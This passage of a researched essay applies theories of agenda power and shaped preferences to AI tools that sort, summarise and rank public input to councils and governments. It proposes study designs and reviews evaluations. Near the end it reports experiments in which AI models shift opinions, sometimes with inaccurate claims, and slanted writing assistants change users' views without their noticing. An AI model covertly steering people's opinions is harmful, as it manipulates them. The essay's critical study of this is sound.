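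The contradiction is real, but Debnam's distinction doesn't depend on it. Of all the objections to nondecisions, this distinction holds up best. A town can dismiss a dishonest official, but that won't help if the obstacle is a rule. Debnam's insistence on intention is less convincing, because whatever US Steel intended, Gary's residents could have had less influence over their air than East Chicago's residents had over theirs.

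Lukes takes a middle position on unintended harm. He says that a drug company exercises power over its customers when it unknowingly sells them a dangerous drug, if it could have found out about the danger, but that cigarette makers did not exercise such power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. A software supplier that had never checked whose complaints its product filtered out would usually be in the drug company's position, because it could have checked.

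### Four rules for a study of non-issues

Few researchers have taken up the problem since. In *Questions for Week 2*, a university course handout, Baumgartner (2010) wrote that everyone "dutifully cites, then ignores" Bachrach and Baratz's argument, and asked students to propose two serious study designs. Crenson's work and the objections that still stand suggest what such a design would need.

A study should start from a harm that the researcher can measure without relying on complaints, because the study has to explain the lack of complaints. Pollution readings and hospital admissions are suitable measures. The researcher should also choose the harms before looking at the politics. For example, a study could take the ten most common causes of hospital admission in a county and check whether the council has discussed each one. If the council has discussed nine and ignored only the lung disease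 caused by the county's largest employer, that is much stronger evidence than a single problem the researcher chose because it was neglected.

Researchers also need a comparison with a place or time in which the suspected cause was weaker but the harm was about the same. Several places are better than one, as Gary and East Chicago illustrate. A change over time can also help. If a town begins to discuss smoke soon after its largest employer sells half its plants to a rival, and the air is no worse, the employer's dominance becomes a more likely explanation for the earlier silence.

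A correlation between powerful companies and quiet towns does not show how the silence came about. To trace the mechanism, the researcher has to find people who had the grievance and learn whether they told anyone, whom they approached, what reply they got and why they stopped. Crenson's interviews with activists in Gary did this. Such evidence can also separate covert control from a general bias built into the rules, since a biased rule will also have stopped complaints that had nothing to do with the company.

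Finally, the researcher should say in advance what result would count against suppression, to avoid repeating the mistake made in Baltimore. In Gary, one such result would have been that cities without a dominant employer ignored equally dirty air for just as long. Another would have been that residents who knew about the health risks and had good information about the effect on jobs said in private that they preferred to leave things as they were.

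For the council that uses AI to sort and summarise residents' letters, the researcher could measure harm by asthma admissions near the factory, using hospital records because the system's own summaries may be hiding the problem. The researcher could compare the council with itself before it bought the system, with similar councils that don't have one, or with clerks sorting a random half of the letters by hand. To trace the mechanism, the researcher would follow each letter about smoke from the inbox to its category, the weekly summary and the agenda, noting where it stopped and who set the rule that stopped it. Suppose each half contains 40 letters about smoke. If the clerks pass 12 to councillors and the software passes one, that is evidence that the software keeps the issue away from them. If each passes one, the software does not explain the difference between what residents write and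 what councillors read, though an older rule that both follow might. If each passes 12 and the council still never discusses smoke, the researcher should look for the obstacle among the councillors.

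## Does AI change which issues and options reach decision-makers?

A letter about smoke can be filtered out at several points before a councillor reads it, and AI can now do the filtering at each of them. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, calls such systems "algorithmic intermediaries" because they actively shape what passes between people. Clerks and editors do this too. A study that used perfect transmission as its baseline would find that both AI and clerks suppress issues, so the fair comparison is between AI and people doing the same job.

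| Where AI filters | What to compare | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting complaints | Software and clerks, each given a random half of the inbox | Letters on each issue that reach a councillor |
| Summarising consultations | An AI summary and one by staff who haven't seen it | Issues that appear in each |
| Drafting briefings | AI and human briefings on the same file | Objections and disagreements that remain |
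| Ranking search results and news | An AI answer, ordinary search results and an editor's selection on the same day | Issues and sources shown |
| Proposing options | Officials who start from an AI draft, a colleague's draft or a blank page | Distinct options |

Some of what residents say can be lost in transcription, before any sorting. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a tool that transcribes and summarises residents' comments at council meetings, and warns that speech recognition makes more errors with Black speakers than with white ones. The tool links each summary to the video so that users can check it.

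### How many issues survive a summary?

*Issue survival* is the share of issues in the raw input that also appear in the summary:

issue survival = issues found in both input and summary ÷ issues found in input

Researchers should list the issues before they see any summary. For example, two people could read a random sample of letters and count something as an issue if at least three residents raise it separately. Suppose they find 40. Other people then look for these 40 in each summary, without knowing who or what wrote it. If the clerks' summary contains 30 of them (75 per cent) and the AI summary contains 26 (65 per cent), the evidence against the AI is the ten-point gap rather than all 14 issues it missed, because the clerks missed 10 themselves.

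The UK Department for Transport has come closest to this test. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) used 9,100 responses to 11 questions, in which human analysts had already identified 165 themes. Without access to their list, CAT found about 124 of the themes (75 per cent), with rates from 57 to 85 per cent depending on the question. Another AI model judged which of CAT's themes matched the analysts' themes.

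A second team of people might also have missed a quarter of the themes. The Department for Transport looked for studies in which human teams had drawn up separate lists from the same responses and found none, so there is no human baseline. Its own results suggest that such lists could differ a good deal, because half of CAT's themes matched nothing on the human list. Some of these may have been trivial or invented, and others may have been issues the analysts overlooked.

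In live consultations, officials read a sample of responses and corrected CAT's list of themes. Of the main themes they ended up with, 90 per cent had been on the original list. This figure is less informative than the 75 per cent because the officials began from CAT's list, so it partly measures how readily they accepted what they were shown. Improvements to the tool probably also explain some of the difference between the two figures.

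A second British tool, Consult, suggests themes for officials to approve and then assigns them to individual responses. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a test on a consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and wrongly assigned themes. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, higher than the 0.710 that two reviewers scored against each other. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (Makinson and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial in Scotland, which gave a score of 0.76 and almost the same ranking of themes as expert reviewers.

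The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process, but the scores of 0.816 and 0.710 are not directly comparable. All the reviewers started from Consult's labels and changed those they disagreed with, so two reviewers who made different changes would end up further from each other than either was from Consult. The scores also come from separate rounds, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes between them. The evaluation does give both comparisons from one round for a smaller batch of responses from an online campaign. In that round, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. Consult's score rose to 0.86 in the next round.

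What the approved list leaves out matters more for agenda control. Reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of responses "None of the above", meaning that the response made a substantive point that no listed theme covered. The rate was almost identical for people with and without disabilities. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes the 4.5 per cent figure as reassurance that no common theme was missing, but in a round of 70,738 responses it amounts to about 3,200. These could be unrelated remarks, or they could include several hundred people making the same unwelcome point, and somebody would have to read them to find out. The test of whether Consult ranked themes correctly also left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses, and an issue that has never been on the agenda may well start out that rare.

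### Different models find different issues

The choice of AI model can change the list of issues drawn from public comments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on an American plan to make shops that accept food benefits stock a wider range of food. All four distinguished support from opposition with 91 to 96 per cent accuracy. But when they named the themes themselves, the average number of themes ranged from 137 to 237 depending on the model. All four put a comment under the same theme in only 1.4 per cent of cases, and in 78 per cent they chose three or four different themes.

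One convenience-store worker wrote that the rules would leave perishable food to spoil. One model labelled this a burden on small stores and another labelled it inventory waste. An official who read only the first label might consider exempting small shops, while one who read only the second might consider relaxing the rules for fresh food.

When the models had to choose from 17 categories written by human experts, all four agreed on 30 per cent of comments. Najera and colleagues argue that the fixed list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. The same could be true of any list that officials approve in advance, whether software or clerks apply it. Some of the disagreement was only about wording, and the researchers could not fully remove that part. Human readings are not stable either. After seeing the models' labels, a human reader changed 21 of 40 labels, and nine of the new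 ones expressed ideas that no model had suggested in the first round.

### Whose views do summaries omit?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models represent people's views when they summarise public opinion. In one part, 1,000 Americans gave their opinion on tariffs and said whether they thought most people would disagree with them. A scoring system then rated from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each person's view. Summaries scored up to 0.08 lower for people who thought they were in a minority than for the rest. On a question about how AI changes life, the gap was about 0.02. Randomly drawn groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

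It is also small and hard to interpret. The scoring system agreed only moderately with human judges, with a correlation of about 0.48, and a summary might reasonably give less space to a view that fewer people hold. The benchmark compared AI summaries only with one another, so we can't tell whether summaries written by people would have treated the minority better.

Even without AI, people can filter out much of what the public submits. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined consultations on AI policy in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 comments respectively. It concluded that the public's comments were lost or never made it into policy. AI may help, because CAT processes every response, while human analysts sometimes read only a sample of a large consultation.

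AI could still narrow the agenda across a country even if it missed no more issues than clerks do. Suppose ten councils each have a 25 per cent chance of missing an issue. If their clerks make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a million. If all ten use the same system and it makes the same mistake everywhere, the chance is 25 per cent. Real clerks share training and prejudices, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but researchers should check whether different councils miss the same issues. If they do, using different models might help, given how much the models disagreed in the American study.

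### Issues that survive only in name

Canada's industry department, ISED, received over 64,600 responses from more than 11,300 participants when it consulted the public on AI in October 2025. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), four AI models sorted the responses into themes, and staff checked that at least 90 per cent of the sorting succeeded. The published summary includes AI-generated text that was "paraphrased or taken directly".

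*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, an analysis by the technology news site BetaKit, counted keywords in the raw responses. Words about economic growth appeared in 35 per cent of entries, ethical harms in 32, environmental harms in 27 and productivity in 21. All four themes are in the official summary, so issue survival is 100 per cent for them. But the summary doesn't give the share of people who raised each theme, and BetaKit suspects that the summary makes productivity look more important than it was to respondents. Keyword counts are crude, since a word like "privacy" counts as a harm even in a sentence praising a company's safeguards.

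The department used the same method on 32 reports from its expert advisers, which makes that part of the summary similar to a minister's briefing. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) compared that part with the reports. Some experts wanted regulation quickly and others warned that broad rules would hurt Canadian firms, but the summary presented trust in AI as a shared goal. It also omitted warnings that the government itself was too slow. Geist relied partly on summaries from ChatGPT and Perplexity, which he had asked for "areas of disagreement", so his comparison may make the experts look more divided than a neutral reading would.

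Researchers testing whether an AI summary preserves public comments could score separately whether it keeps the topic, what people demanded, roughly how many supported the demand, and any disagreement about it. If 60 residents demand that a factory stop running at night, a summary saying that "residents commented on operating hours" would pass a test that checked only the topic, even though it omits the demand.

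They would also need every draft, because officials soften advice without AI too, and Geist mainly blames the government. The software weakened the demand if its output already said "operating hours", but not if the output said "stop night shifts" and an official changed it.

### Sources in AI search

Councillors and residents also learn about issues from search engines and news, where AI increasingly selects the sources. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises several audits. In one audit of 55,393 queries, nearly 30 per cent of the websites cited in Google's AI Overviews (AI-written answers shown with search results) were not on the first page of ordinary results. Another audit compared Google Search, AI Overviews and the Gemini assistant on 11,500 queries. The average overlap between their sources was below 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no shared sources) to 1 (identical lists). Two lists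 of ten that share three sources would score 0.18.

AI search therefore changes which sources people see, but may not change which issues. In a third audit, five AI search systems covered a similar range of topics to Google's ordinary results but used markedly different sources.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measured how much ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity concentrate their citations on a few websites. Their combined Gini index was 0.68, where 0 means they cite every site equally often and values near 1 mean a few sites get almost all the citations. ChatGPT's citations were the most concentrated and Copilot's the least. Newspapers also quote some sources far more than others, so we can't tell whether 0.68 represents a narrowing without the same figure for newspapers. Citations are also an incomplete record, because a system may visit pages it doesn't cite (*From Prompt to Recommendation*,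 2026).

For the factory, a researcher could ask several AI assistants and an ordinary search engine about the proposed extension, and compare the results with the local newspaper's coverage. The researcher would mainly check whether a reader would learn about the asthma admissions, regardless of which website the information came from.

### Does AI narrow the options?

The second indicator, *option range*, measures how many distinct courses of action a group considers and how evenly its proposals are spread among them. If p is the share of proposals that favour each option:

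option range = 1 ÷ (sum of p² over all options)

Suppose officials make 100 proposals for reducing smoke. If ten options, such as filters or shorter hours, each get ten proposals, the range is 10. If one option gets 91 proposals and the other nine get one each, the range is only 1.2, even though there are still ten options. Two proposals count as the same option if they would commit the council to the same action, however they are worded. The calculation should pool all the officials' proposals, because AI could give every official a longer list while making the lists alike.

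To test whether AI narrows the range of options officials consider, researchers would ask officials to write down their options, show them an AI draft, and then ask again. Other officials, chosen at random, would see a colleague's draft instead. If the range falls from 10 to 6 after the AI draft and from 10 to 7 after the colleague's, three of the four points lost come from reading someone else's draft first, and one is due to AI.

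*DOCKET* (2026) provides some evidence that AI text is narrower than what people write. It compared model-written comments on proposed American regulations with comments from the public. About 60 per cent of the claims in the model-written comments were procedural, compared with 16 per cent in the human ones. Personal experience made up only 0.8 per cent of the models' claims. *DOCKET* suggests that the restrictive language of such comments may be one reason. The comparison doesn't show what happens when people use AI as an assistant, because a resident might mention their family's asthma in the draft or ask the model to include it.

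AI can also widen a discussion. *The Empty Chair* (2025) studies a tool that creates imaginary participants to add perspectives missing from a policy debate. It acknowledges that models are worse at representing minority views and may caricature the people who hold them. A council using such a tool could feel that it had consulted tenants when it had only consulted an imitation of them. Researchers should therefore record which options came from real residents.

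A narrower range of options is not always a loss, since the AI draft may have removed proposals that were illegal or would not have worked. Independent engineers and lawyers could assess the missing options without knowing who dropped them. If they find a workable one, residents could ask the council to restore it. If residents keep asking and it never returns to the council's papers, they have lost influence over what the council considers.

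### Too many letters

An issue can also fail to reach decision-makers because they receive too many messages about something else. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 letters to the council are about smoke, and somebody then uses AI to send 9,000 differently worded letters about parking. The share about smoke falls from 8 per cent to 0.8 per cent, so a summary that lists only themes above 5 per cent will omit smoke, even though nobody has removed any letters.

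*DOCKET* reports growing concern that AI-written input could overwhelm systems for public deliberation, and that better style and framing could help more comments get past filters. This matters in the United States because agencies have to answer significant comments. Organised campaigns sent identical letters long before AI, so they are the natural baseline for comparison. Staff can easily group identical letters, but thousands of differently worded ones are harder to recognise as a campaign.

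The council could check that each sender lives in the area and count people instead of letters, since what matters is how many people hold a view. That would make it harder for residents to complain anonymously, which some factory workers might need to do. Detecting AI-written text would not solve the problem, because a resident who writes poor English may use AI to describe a real illness. Researchers could measure the damage from generated letters by adding them to a copy of the inbox and counting how many it takes before the summary no longer mentions smoke, both when software sorts the letters and when clerks do.

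Any filter against floods of letters would also control which issues reach the council. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how better spam filtering gave email users much cleaner inboxes, while the organised capacity to challenge how the filtering was governed collapsed. Filtering a council's inbox could have the same effect. To find out, the council could have people read a random sample of rejected letters each month and publish how many came from real residents. It would also need to tell those residents that the filter had rejected their letters, and record whether their objections led anyone to change it.

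## How can shaped wants be told apart from freely formed ones?

Tracing a complaint from the inbox to the agenda works only if somebody complains. If the residents near the factory had no objection to the smoke, even in private, Bachrach and Baratz would have presumed that they agreed with how things were. Lukes thought this presumption overlooked the most effective kind of power, which keeps people from forming grievances at all. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974, expanded in 2005 and 2021), he argued that people may put up with a bad arrangement because they can imagine no alternative, or because they have come to see it as natural or even good for them.

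Wants can be shaped by means as ordinary as schools, news and control over information, but people also learn much of what they rightly believe in these ways. Lukes could not decide whether rational persuasion is a form of power, since it changes what people think, but through reasons they accept. Every want has causes, so it isn't enough to show that something influenced people. A researcher has to establish what they would want without that influence, and how it kept them from wanting it. Lukes (2012) notes that mainstream economists avoid the problem by taking people's preferences as given.

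### Real interests

Lukes calls what people would want otherwise their "real interests", meaning what they would choose if they could decide with some independence from whoever has power over them, for example through democratic participation. He cites a similar definition by the political theorist William Connolly, in which one policy is more in your interest than another if you would choose it for yourself after experiencing the results of both. By this definition, the residents have a real interest in smoke filters if they would choose filters after living both with and without them, costs included.

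Critics replied that this lets an observer overrule the people observed. Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (2013) quotes David West's charge that Lukes's analysis sustains the perspective used to justify paternalism. Colin Hay complained that it treats ordinary people as victims of a deception that an enlightened academic can see through. Ted Benton, more practically, asked how anyone could know when enough of the power had been removed for people's choices to count as their own, and whether a third party might be influencing them by then. He added that if the experiment requires imagining people with an entirely different upbringing, they may no longer be the same people.

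Lukes answered in 2005 that there is no single correct list of real interests. Which interests matter depends on what the researcher is trying to explain, and the researcher has to justify the choice. He also reinterpreted "false consciousness", the Marxist term for people's failure to see their own interests, as the result of a power to mislead. He argued that researchers can recognise that some people have this power without claiming privileged access to the truth.

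This is a considerable retreat. A researcher who chooses health as the relevant interest can show that smoke harms it, but not that residents who care more about wages are mistaken. Lukes mentions Christians who refuse life-saving treatment because they believe accepting it would damn them. Still, the narrower claim is easier to test, because the researcher can name the missing fact or option. It also weakens the charge of paternalism. If a study finds that residents would object to the smoke if they knew about the asthma admissions, the council can inform them of the admissions and ask again instead of deciding for them.

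### A coal valley in Appalachia

Gaventa, one of Lukes's students, made the fullest attempt to turn Lukes's idea into a method. For *Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa, 1982; first published in 1980), he studied the Clear Fork Valley, a mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee that a British company with absentee owners had dominated for decades. The valley was rich in coal, but many residents were out of work or malnourished, and miners risked black lung, mutilation and death. Gaventa wanted to know why, despite some violent union struggles, people went along with this arrangement most of the time.

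Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of study notes on the opening chapter of Gaventa's book, outlines a procedure that begins with history. The researcher first finds out whether people chose the present arrangement or stopped challenging it after losing. In Gaventa's theory, each defeat makes another attempt less likely, which leaves the winners free to build higher barriers and spread beliefs that justify their position. So if residents fought a company, lost repeatedly and then fell silent, resignation is a better explanation for their silence than it would be if they had never objected.

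The researcher next compares the group with others that are equally deprived but live under different power relations, much as Crenson compared Gary with East Chicago. Another test is to watch what people do when control weakens, or when outside help gives them new opportunities. Lukes gives the example of Czechs in 1968, when the communist government briefly relaxed its control. If none of this reveals a mechanism that kept people quiet, or evidence that they would otherwise have acted, the researcher should conclude that their agreement may be genuine. This rule answers Polsby's objection that such studies had no way to find that nobody had shaped what people want.

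But control rarely just disappears. Coal mining in the valley has since collapsed, and Gaventa and Schwartzman found in *Power and Just Transitions* that new forms of power emerged there while old ones remained. Benton's worry about third parties was justified here. After a dominant company declines, people's statements may reflect whoever has influence now.

Gaventa has also revised his account of the valley. *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (Gaventa, 2018) described two large community organisations, one in Tennessee and one in Kentucky, that began as small groups in places under tight corporate control and went on to fight destructive mining and unequal taxation. Both grew out of research by activists who documented who owned the land and organised residents around the findings. This suggests that a lack of information had helped keep people quiet, although the activists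 organised residents as well as informing them.

In *Beyond the Prepositions*, Gaventa (2020) wrote that dozens of examples of resistance had either gone unobserved in his earlier research or emerged since. If he overlooked resistance in the 1970s, the valley he studied was never as quiet as he had thought. Resistance that began later would fit his original theory, in which quiet people act once the balance of power shifts. Dating each group's first meeting would help to show which examples he missed and which came later.

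The valley used to be mostly pro-union and Democratic, but in 2016 Donald Trump won about 80 per cent of the vote in its four counties. Gaventa argues that presidential voting can hide the local organising that goes on alongside it. That is a reason not to treat election results as evidence of consent, but the activists may not speak for their neighbours. A researcher who attributed the vote to manipulation simply because it seemed to go against the voters' interests would be assuming what the study was supposed to find out.

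### What quiet people say in private

Gaventa credits his change of emphasis to the political scientist James Scott, whose *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* appeared in 1990. Scott had studied slaves, serfs, untouchables and peasants, and thought that most of them had not been persuaded to agree with their masters. They flattered their masters in public because anything else was dangerous. Among themselves, in slave quarters or taverns, they mocked them and imagined the social order reversed. Scott called these two kinds of behaviour the "public transcript" and the "hidden transcript". A historian who has only the public transcript will conclude that these groups agreed with their masters.

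Interviews can produce a public transcript too. Residents may tell a researcher they don't mind the smoke because a cousin works at the factory, or because they suspect the council will see their answers. The researcher should therefore use interviewers with no ties to the council or the company, speak to people away from their supervisors and families, and spend enough time in the town to hear what residents joke about.

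Jokes are risky evidence because they can mean almost anything. In *Extending Gaventa*, Abraham suggests that Gaventa could have treated welfare fraud in the valley as resistance to the officials who ran the system. Perhaps it was, but people also cheat because they need the money. Lukes objects that Scott presumes compliance is tactical wherever there is no direct evidence of what people think. This is the opposite mistake to assuming that everyone who seems content is dominated. Lukes also points out that people can pretend and believe at the same time, or come to believe what they at first only pretended to believe. In the 2025 preface published by Circus Bazaar, he gives the example of people who censor themselves out of fear and end up embracing the limits.

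Scott's evidence came mostly from places where masters used open force, and he thought that force makes people less likely to comply willingly. His findings are therefore a weak guide to a town where nobody threatens anyone. He also allowed that subordinates may come to accept their position if they have nowhere to talk freely among themselves, as in some prisons. Residents with an AI assistant can talk freely, but if each of them asks the assistant about the smoke and never mentions it to a neighbour, they may not discover that others mind it too.

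### Five tests and where they fail

Consider four reasons why residents might accept the smoke, and what each would lead a researcher to expect:

| Reason | In confidential answers | If the AI assistant is switched off | After hearing about asthma | If filters become available and jobs are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They knew the risks and preferred the jobs | Acceptance | No change | No change, since they knew | Many choose filters if the cost is low |
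| The assistant left out asthma | Acceptance | Little change until they learn about it elsewhere | Many object | Many choose filters once they know the risk |
| They fear losing their jobs | Objections | No change | Objections stay private | They object openly |
| They have stopped wanting what they think they can't have | Acceptance | No change | Perhaps no change | Many choose filters |

No column separates all four, so a researcher would have to combine tests.

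**Comparing wants before and after exposure** shows whether an influence had an effect. Suppose opposition to the factory's extension falls from 60 to 40 per cent in the year after residents start using the assistant, and from 60 to 55 per cent in a similar town without it. The assistant may then account for 15 of the 20 points. But it might have changed residents' minds by telling them, truthfully, that a new furnace would halve the smoke. The researcher would have to check whether those who changed their minds now believe more true things about the factory or fewer. The comparison also can't be made for people who grew up with the influence, because they have no "before".

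**Removing the influence** works best as a test for wants that need constant reinforcement. Lukes quotes the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who observed that a church keeps its followers by tirelessly repeating its message, and that the church suffered incalculable losses when the French Revolution interrupted it. Wants that survive removal are ambiguous, because the effects of both good teaching and thorough indoctrination last after the influence ends. The test can also miss an influence when another one is enough to produce the same effect. If two assistants both leave out asthma, switching off only one of them still leaves residents uninformed.

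**Telling people how a want arose** and asking whether they still endorse it respects their judgment more than the other tests do. A careful version would give one randomly chosen group the asthma figures, and another the same figures plus the fact that the assistant had omitted them. Any difference between the groups would be a reaction to the omission rather than to the health risk. Some people might reject a reasonable want because they are angry at having been misled. Others might endorse a want because the influence that produced it also shaped the standards they judge it by. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1869 that Victorian women were taught from their earliest years to see submission as their ideal. A woman who had accepted that ideal could learn how she came to hold it and still endorse it.

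**Comparing private with public answers** follows from Scott's argument. *Theorizing Everyday Resistance and Political Transformation* describes the gap between the two transcripts as a guide to the limits of ideological control. One way to measure it is to give half of the residents, chosen at random, four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus "the factory should stop at night". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 per cent agree with the extra statement, though nobody has had to admit it. If only 10 per cent say so when asked directly, about a fifth of residents are hiding their opinion. The 30 per cent estimate is rough: with 500 people in each half, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 18 to 42 per cent. The method also detects only opinions hidden out of fear or embarrassment, since people whose wants have been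 successfully shaped will give the same answer in private.

**Regret** comes closest to Connolly's definition, because it is a judgment by someone who has experienced the result. Some users of AI assistants have expressed regret in their chats. But people also regret free choices that turned out badly, and they may feel no regret if they never learn what the alternative was like.

### Wants trimmed to what seems possible

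The last row of the table is the hardest case. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this to illustrate *adaptive preferences*, wants that people unknowingly adjust to fit what they think they can get. He distinguished them from deliberate adjustment, as when a Stoic trains himself to want less, and from changes of mind due to experience.

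Elster doubted that rulers could produce such resignation on purpose. Lukes sees no reason why they couldn't, though it can also arise without anyone intending it. If the council ignored all complaints for ten years because its software misfiled them, residents might stop caring about the smoke, just as they might if someone had planned it.

Survey results can be misleading, as in an example that the economist Amartya Sen discusses. In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked widows and widowers about their health. Only 2.5 per cent of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. None of the widows called their health "indifferent", but 45.6 per cent of the widowers did. Sen reads the widows' answers as quiet acceptance of deprivation rather than as a sign of better health, because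 women in India were considerably worse off than men in health and nutrition. The widows may instead have been hiding their complaints from the interviewers, a possibility that Scott might have raised and that the percentages can't rule out.

Most of the five tests fail on such a person. She has no earlier period to compare with, there may be no single influence to remove, she endorses her situation, and she says the same in private. The remaining test is to give her a real alternative and see whether she takes it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose members soon stopped seeing value in traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them. Lukes finds this example compelling, provided the groups did not pressure their members. He also cites the untouchables who converted to Buddhism in 1956 with their leader B. R. Ambedkar,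 after outsiders had thought for generations that the lower castes accepted their place.

In the factory case, the council could offer a binding vote on filters, with the cost stated and jobs guaranteed. If residents who had said they didn't mind the smoke now vote for filters, their contentment may have depended on thinking that nothing could be done. Adjusting to a real limit is sensible, so the change alone doesn't show that power produced their contentment. Before the vote, the researcher should ask residents what they think is possible and have independent engineers check the answers. If affordable filters had been on sale for years and residents believed that none existed, the researcher should then find out where that belief came from.

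### Asking people whether they have a say

Election surveys have long asked respondents whether people like themselves have any say in what the government does. Such questions cost little to ask, and they can show whether people feel shut out. But the Bengal figures give reason not to treat the answers as a measure of influence. People who expect little may be satisfied with a polite reply, while those used to getting their way may feel ignored after losing one vote.

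People can also err by overestimating their own power. Gaventa quotes Scott's remark that subordinate groups often seem to do this. Slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, so at least some of them must have been more hopeful than the facts warranted. An AI system that answers every letter within a minute, thanks the writer and summarises the concern correctly could encourage the same mistake, even if no letter ever changed a decision.

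More specific questions would help. The survey could ask when residents last requested something from the council, what happened, and whom they would approach if they wanted the night shifts to end. It could also describe an invented resident, such as a woman who complained about noise and got the working hours changed, and ask how much say she has. If two neighbours rate her very differently, they are using the scale differently, and the researcher can adjust their answers about themselves.

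People's feeling of having a say is most informative when compared with a measure of their actual influence. In the earlier planning example, residents' objections at first raised the refusal rate by 30 percentage points and later by only four. If 60 per cent of residents feel that they have a say in both periods, their sense of influence hasn't fallen with their actual influence. If fewer residents feel that they have a say while objections have the same effect as before, the council may instead have a problem with publicity or trust.

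### How much should contentment count?

Contentment is only weak evidence that people had good information and real options. Suppose 90 per cent of towns whose residents had both would be content, as would 60 per cent of towns whose residents had been misled. If the two kinds of town are equally common, learning that a town is content raises the chance that its residents were well informed from 50 to 60 per cent.

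Now the researcher gives the residents the asthma figures, a costed alternative and a confidential vote. Suppose that 80 per cent of contented, well-informed towns would still accept the smoke, but only 20 per cent of contented, misled ones would. If this town accepts it, the chance that its residents were well informed all along rises to about 86 per cent. A researcher who discounted the residents' answers both before and after the vote would still put that chance at 50 per cent. The percentages are invented, but they show why a researcher can't ignore what people say they want.

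Nussbaum argues for doubt using the example of a woman who has no property rights, no schooling and no right to divorce, and who expects a beating if she looks for a job. If this woman says she endorses traditions of self-denial, Nussbaum doesn't think we should necessarily treat that as the last word. But Nussbaum's doubt rests on facts about the woman's options, which anyone can check, and it would weaken if the options improved and the woman's answer stayed the same. The factory study could adopt the same standard by stating in advance what information and options residents must have before their answer counts. If residents have these and still prefer the factory as it is, the researcher should accept that this is what they want.

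## What do experiments show about AI changing people's opinions?

The residents near the factory may have come to accept the smoke because of what an AI assistant told them, but only if such systems can change opinions. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to AI that favours one side of an issue. In some experiments the AI argues its case openly, while in others it makes suggestions as people write or shop, and nobody tells them that the suggestions lean one way. Influence that people don't notice is closer to preference shaping, because they have no reason to argue back or look for the other side.

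### Open persuasion

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked almost 77,000 UK adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with an AI model and rate it again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for one side, and the conversations lasted about nine minutes. Averaged across versions of the experiment, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. For one model, GPT-4o, the researchers followed up a month later and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

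Factual claims seem to account for most of the models' persuasive effect. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. About 19 per cent of the models' claims were inaccurate, and the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more errors. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making more claims.

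In the companion study in *Nature*, by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to Nature Asia, they knew it would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that about a third of this remained a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject most voters had presumably thought about much less than Trump, the shift was more than 10 points.

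People persuade one another too, so a fair test of AI needs a human comparison. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to prepare, and gave cash prizes for success. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had since received coaching. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write in the time available.

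Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models encouraged British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The model instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The encouragement could even increase the influence of supporters who had never got round to signing anything.

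### Influence that people do not notice

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set to favour either a positive or a critical view. Afterwards, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. The critical assistant moved opinion about as far the other way. Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations (SD), a unit that compares a shift with how much people's answers normally vary.

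Few people noticed the slant. Of those who shared the view in the suggestions, 10 per cent thought the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who held the opposite view. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion" and note that a model can be slanted by accident.

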